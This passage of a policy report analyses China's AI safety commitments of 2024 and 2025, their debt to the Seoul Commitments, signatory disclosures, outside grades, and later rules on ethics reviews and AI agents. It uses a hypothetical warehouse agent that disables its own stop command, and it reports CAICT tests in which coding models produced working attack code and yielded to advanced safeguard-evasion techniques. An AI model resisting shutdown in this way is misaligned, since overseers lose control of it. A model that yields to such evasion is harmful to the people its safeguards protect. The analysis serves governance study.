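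The evidence for a foreign model is stronger. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, seven months before the alliance's announcement, 16 companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), usually called the Seoul Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Singer finds similar and "sometimes identical" language in the Seoul and Chinese texts and sees good reasons to believe that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. He also reports that the creators of the Seoul Commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so some of the companies that later signed the Chinese commitments probably knew of the plan early on.

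A comparison of the two documents supports him. The Seoul text opens with a list of current best practices that includes red-teaming, cybersecurity, public reports on capabilities and limitations, research on societal risks, and the use of AI against "the world's greatest challenges". Commitments II to VI take up these subjects in the same order, and Commitment VI also ends with a promise to help with society's most pressing challenges. Such a promise is odd in a list of safety measures, so it is unlikely to appear in the same place in both documents by chance.

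Seoul may not have been the direct source, however. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release for the summit, says that the Seoul Commitments build on earlier texts, including voluntary commitments by companies in the United States. CAICT's drafters could have worked from one of those. Identical English wording is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the December commitments were issued in Chinese and a translator who knew the Seoul text may have borrowed its phrases.

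CAICT certainly kept up with Western practice. When it later asked signatories how they were carrying out the commitments, it referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the companies' own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The preamble to the commitments is also written with a foreign audience in mind. It calls self-discipline key to earning "the trust of the global community", whereas the Joint Pledge referred to promoting ethics and self-discipline in China's own industry.

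Singer sees a pattern in which China launches a domestic project in its own political language shortly before it joins an international one. In October 2023, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British AI summit. Something similar happened on a small scale after the 2024 Commitments, when the British government added names to the Seoul list on 7 February 2025 and MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in Chinese companies on it. The additions included MiniMax and 01.AI, so three of the 17 companies had now signed both texts.

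The evidence suggests that most of the content was modelled on the Seoul commitments, or on the American commitments behind them. The alliance's earlier work supplied the organisation and the habit of writing such texts. Some of the content, such as the detailed clauses on data poisoning and penetration testing, has no close parallel in either source and may have come from CAICT's security specialists.

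### The missing thresholds

The Chinese commitments omit the central part of the Seoul text, so AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) overstates the similarity when it says that they "closely mirror" those made in Seoul. In Seoul, companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They also agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, monitor how close a model is to a threshold, and say in advance what they will do if it reaches one. If they cannot bring the risk back below the threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

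This could decide whether the warehouse agent goes on sale. A company with a threshold for loss of control would have to assess the agent against it and withhold the agent if no remedy worked. But companies write their own thresholds, and a company with thresholds only for biological weapons and cyberattacks could sell the agent without breaking its framework. The Seoul text also applies only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so it would not cover an agent built on an older model.

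The Chinese text has nothing equivalent. The "risk baselines" in Commitment I come closest, but the text attaches no consequences to them. The Chinese text is more demanding in other respects. Singer notes its fuller requirements on data and infrastructure, and its line on open-source safety, which matters because China's leading developers publish their models' weights. The Chinese text does not mention the theft of unreleased weights or rewards for outsiders who find flaws, both of which the Seoul text covers.

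Singer suggests an economic reason for the missing thresholds. The Chinese government wants AI to lift growth, and after the lasting damage of its crackdown on technology companies, it wants to show that it is not overregulating. Firm red lines could have given the opposite impression. Singer offers this only as a possibility and cites no drafter or internal document. The explanation also fits poorly with Li's use of "red line" in Davos, although a premier can endorse a principle without wanting companies to write stopping rules.

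Another possible reason is that the state already controls releases by requiring generative AI systems to be registered. Provincial and national authorities must both approve a system, and they had approved 302 by the end of 2024. Companies may have seen little point in promising to stop a release that the government could stop anyway. But the official tests focus on content, so they are a poor substitute for a threshold on dangerous capabilities.

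The omission of thresholds makes little formal difference to Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, which are committed to setting them under the Seoul Commitments. However, AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that no Chinese company had fulfilled those commitments.

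## How the commitments were revised and carried out, 2025 to 2026

On 26 July 2025, a revised version of the alliance's commitments appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai as the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework (中国人工智能安全承诺框架, the "2025 Framework"). CAICT led the revision, this time as a member of a newer body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

CnAISDA began in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, some of which test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad and shows few signs of taking on domestic work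 such as testing. In October 2025 it still had no staff or budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers. At the Shanghai launch, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, became the first to confirm publicly that CnAISDA has official support, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

The founding members Concordia AI lists are universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. None is a commercial AI company, although the duties in the 2025 Framework clearly belong to companies. It is uncertain which companies have accepted the Framework. In January 2026, CAICT counted 22 signatories of the 2024 Commitments, and its report mentions the Framework separately, without signatories. But Concordia AI treats the same 22 as signatories of the Framework.

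AI Frontiers wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". A reader objected in the comments that the second round was only a plan for future work, which companies had not yet signed. CAICT's count fits the reader's account better, so DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence that the company had backed away from the commitments.

### Changes to the text

The first five commitments are the same as in 2024. In the seventh, which is new, companies promise to join international exchanges on AI safety, share their experience of managing risks, and improve the public's AI literacy and skills. A company could probably meet this commitment by giving a conference talk and running a training course. The seventh commitment restores the Joint Pledge's promise to educate the public, but not its promise to retrain workers.

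The change to the sixth commitment is more important. In 2024, companies promised to assess bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. They now promise to assess the risk of misuse in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk settings. The Chinese text, which Wang printed in full beside the official English, does not mention agents, robots, bias or loss of control either, so the omission did not arise in translation. Neither version defines a frontier field or a high-risk setting.

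Misuse involves a person with bad intentions, such as someone who asks a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon. A warehouse agent that disables its own stop command is a different problem because nobody is misusing it. The 2024 wording loosely covered such an agent, but under the 2025 wording, only the general duties to manage risks and test models still apply to it.

CAICT may have made this change deliberately. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the launch session that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Four months later, a CAICT report rated loss of control over artificial general intelligence a "medium-low" priority, judging it very severe but unlikely in the near term. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* points out that the report did not discuss the weapons Yu had warned about, so CAICT was hardly following a settled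 ranking of risks.

The 2025 Framework may have omitted agents simply to keep its wording from becoming outdated, or because standards bodies were expected to deal with them. In April 2026 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published a 90-page report that identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, so the omission does not show that China had lost interest in agents.

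The 2025 Framework still has no thresholds at which a company must stop. This is surprising, because CnAISDA called in its founding document for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Around the time of the conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is a CnAISDA member, also published a risk management framework with Concordia AI. It includes red lines and early warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication, and the two organizations tested 18 large models against them.

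The English and Chinese preambles also differ on whose trust commitments to self-discipline help to gain. The English has "the trust of the international community", but the Chinese has 社会信任, the trust of society. The English version of the 2024 preamble has a similar line about the global community. If the Chinese original of 2024 also used 社会信任, that line is poor evidence that the drafters had foreign readers in mind, because the translators may have added the appeal to them.

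### What the signatories disclosed

When CAICT released the 2025 Framework, it promised to implement it through disclosure by signatories and "testing and verification". Disclosure was already under way. CAICT had given the signatories of the 2024 Commitments until 15 March 2025 to describe their safety teams, evaluation datasets and other measures, and in July CAICT and the alliance opened a website with the results.

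According to CAICT, 18 companies took part and the site presents 43 practices, arranged under the six original commitments. Topics include the structure of safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. Companies chose what to report, and CAICT had not checked the contents. If each company had described one practice under each commitment, there would have been 108 entries, though this comparison is rough because one entry may combine several companies' answers. Concordia AI found the entries "relatively generic", with no detailed insight into any one company's practices.

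The website also listed five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. With the original 17, that makes 22, the same number CAICT gave in January 2026, so apparently nobody else joined in the intervening six months. Moonshot AI, Baichuan and ModelBest were therefore still missing. Moonshot's absence matters most because it has become one of China's leading developers. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry bulletin, reported that Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026.

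If all 18 companies were signatories, four of the 22 disclosed nothing. Those four may be among the five newcomers, which had only just joined. CAICT does not name the companies that did not disclose, and no signatory is known to have faced any consequence for failing to act.

CAICT's January report gives more specific examples of what some signatories do. iFlytek audits the code of its model-training platform and runs penetration tests to find flaws such as unauthorised access. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI risks. The commitments call for measures of this kind, but CAICT selected the examples, and it acknowledges help with the report from China Mobile, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

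The report discusses problems more openly when it covers companies in general. According to the report, the AI safety team in a large corporate group usually belongs to one business unit and struggles to coordinate the technical, legal and research departments. A company can therefore keep its promise to form a safety team without giving that team the power to delay a product.

### Testing

Verification had not started by January 2026. CAICT wrote then that industry could in future use trial environments and work with third parties to verify disclosures. An obstacle, it wrote, was that Chinese testers had not agreed on methods, datasets or measures, which made it hard to compare results between institutions.

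By then, CAICT had tested models from some signatories for a different purpose. In November 2025 it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Its coding benchmark contains more than 15,000 test items in nine programming languages and uses 13 attack methods. CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

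In tests where users without expertise asked for attack code, 32.7 percent of attempts produced code that worked, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced techniques to get around their safeguards. They resisted 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

Even a high-risk rating would not prove that a company had broken its promise to test models before release, because that promise sets no pass mark. The results are harder to reconcile with the promise of "appropriate" safety measures for open-source work, because anyone who downloads an open model can use it without the developer's supervision. But CAICT did not present the tests as a check on the commitments, and Concordia AI's account does not link the ratings to specific companies.

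State enforcement is much larger in scale. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI applications, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the July digest of the law firm Merits & Tree (2026).

### The Seoul signatories and outside grades

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had also joined the Seoul Commitments and had therefore committed to publishing a safety framework. Signatories were expected to share their work before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). MiniMax and 01.AI joined on the Friday before the summit, so they had one weekend to do this.

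The evidence on Zhipu conflicts. AI Frontiers wrote that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments. A month later, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, listed Zhipu's framework as published and its implementation as in progress in its indicator on the commitments (2025). They could both be right, since a company can publish a framework that does not yet meet every requirement. The institute did not assess MiniMax or 01.AI, and no published framework from either is known.

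The institute later graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Chinese companies did poorly:

| Area | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic (highest overall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
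| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

All three Chinese companies had signed the 2024 Commitments. Zhipu had also signed in Seoul, but it got the same grade for its safety framework as Alibaba, which had not. Zhipu and DeepSeek had each received an overall grade of D the previous winter.

The grades probably understate what Chinese companies do internally, because an outside assessor cannot credit work that a company does not disclose. Secrecy is less of an excuse for poor grades on information sharing, since the signatories had promised to publish their models' limitations and their safety measures. The institute also found that even the leading Western developers were retreating from earlier commitments.

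Some Chinese developers have since taken further steps. Concordia AI's briefs from September and October 2026 cover a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks. Not all of these steps can be credited to the commitments, because Moonshot had not signed them when CAICT last published a count.

### Ethics reviews and the agent pact

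On 2 April 2026, MIIT and nine other institutions issued measures that settle much of what the Joint Pledge had left open about ethics reviews. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they go ahead. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An institution may use an outside service centre, but the same centre cannot do both reviews of a project.

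Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reported that the draft measures had required committees only "where conditions permit", and that the final version dropped that phrase. A company can therefore no longer avoid the requirement by saying it lacks the means. However, the measures are a trial version, and Yao (2026) calls them a "pilot guideline" in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, an article for the official Science and Technology Daily. According to Yao, a review should consider six aspects, including fairness, controllability and privacy, all of which the Joint Pledge also covered.

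Supporting standards, which CAICT and another state institute plan to write, will determine how strict the reviews are. CAICT has also signalled that it may set up its own review centre. It would then carry out reviews under standards it had helped write, while still running the alliance whose members need those reviews.

Companies meanwhile continued to sign pledges. The July 2026 pact on personal data and AI agents came from the Internet Society of China (中国互联网协会), which TechNode calls the China Internet Association. The pact is meant to standardise how agents collect, process and use personal data. The society is also close to the state. One of its vice-chairs, Zhao Zhiguo, is a former chief engineer of MIIT (Wang Xinyu and Zhang Han, 2026).

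### Trial run or substitute?

Such pledges can be read as a way for companies to try out duties that the state later makes binding. The ethics reviews fit this reading, as did users' earlier right to refuse personalised recommendations. The agent pact seems to fit it too, since within weeks the national standards authority ordered work on a mandatory security standard for agent applications. On 29 July TC260 opened a consultation on how agents interact, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* (2026). Zhao (2026), in *China's new AI rules*, sees a general shift from broad principles to detailed, operational rules.

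But the order of events is only limited evidence that the pact was a trial of the rules. TC260 had made agent safety a priority for 2026 and proposed its eight standards in April, three months before the pact. Regulators and companies were probably responding to the same new products, in which case the pact was mainly a way for companies to prepare for the rules.

On the other reading, a pledge substitutes for regulation and lets the state show concern about a risk without burdening its companies. Singer and colleagues see something like this in CnAISDA, which gives China a voice in global discussions without imposing binding safety requirements that could make its developers less competitive. Enforcement also supports this reading. Chinese regulators remain focused on content and information security rather than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control, according to Asia Society's *Reporting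 Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Companies have made promises about those severe risks, but nobody verifies that they keep them.

Regulators have also softened a strict requirement that industry would have found hard to meet. A draft rule on AI companions, published in December 2025, required a human to take over in dangerous situations, such as when a user was thinking of suicide. The final version, from April 2026, instead requires "necessary intervention measures" and a call to a guardian or emergency contact.

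The view that the commitments substitute for binding rules has become somewhat less plausible since the summer of 2026. In April, articles in state media still argued that conditions were not ripe for a national AI law, but on 31 July the NDRC promised to speed up work on one. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to biological risks from AI. A binding requirement to test for either risk would be much stronger evidence against this view, but none is known so far.
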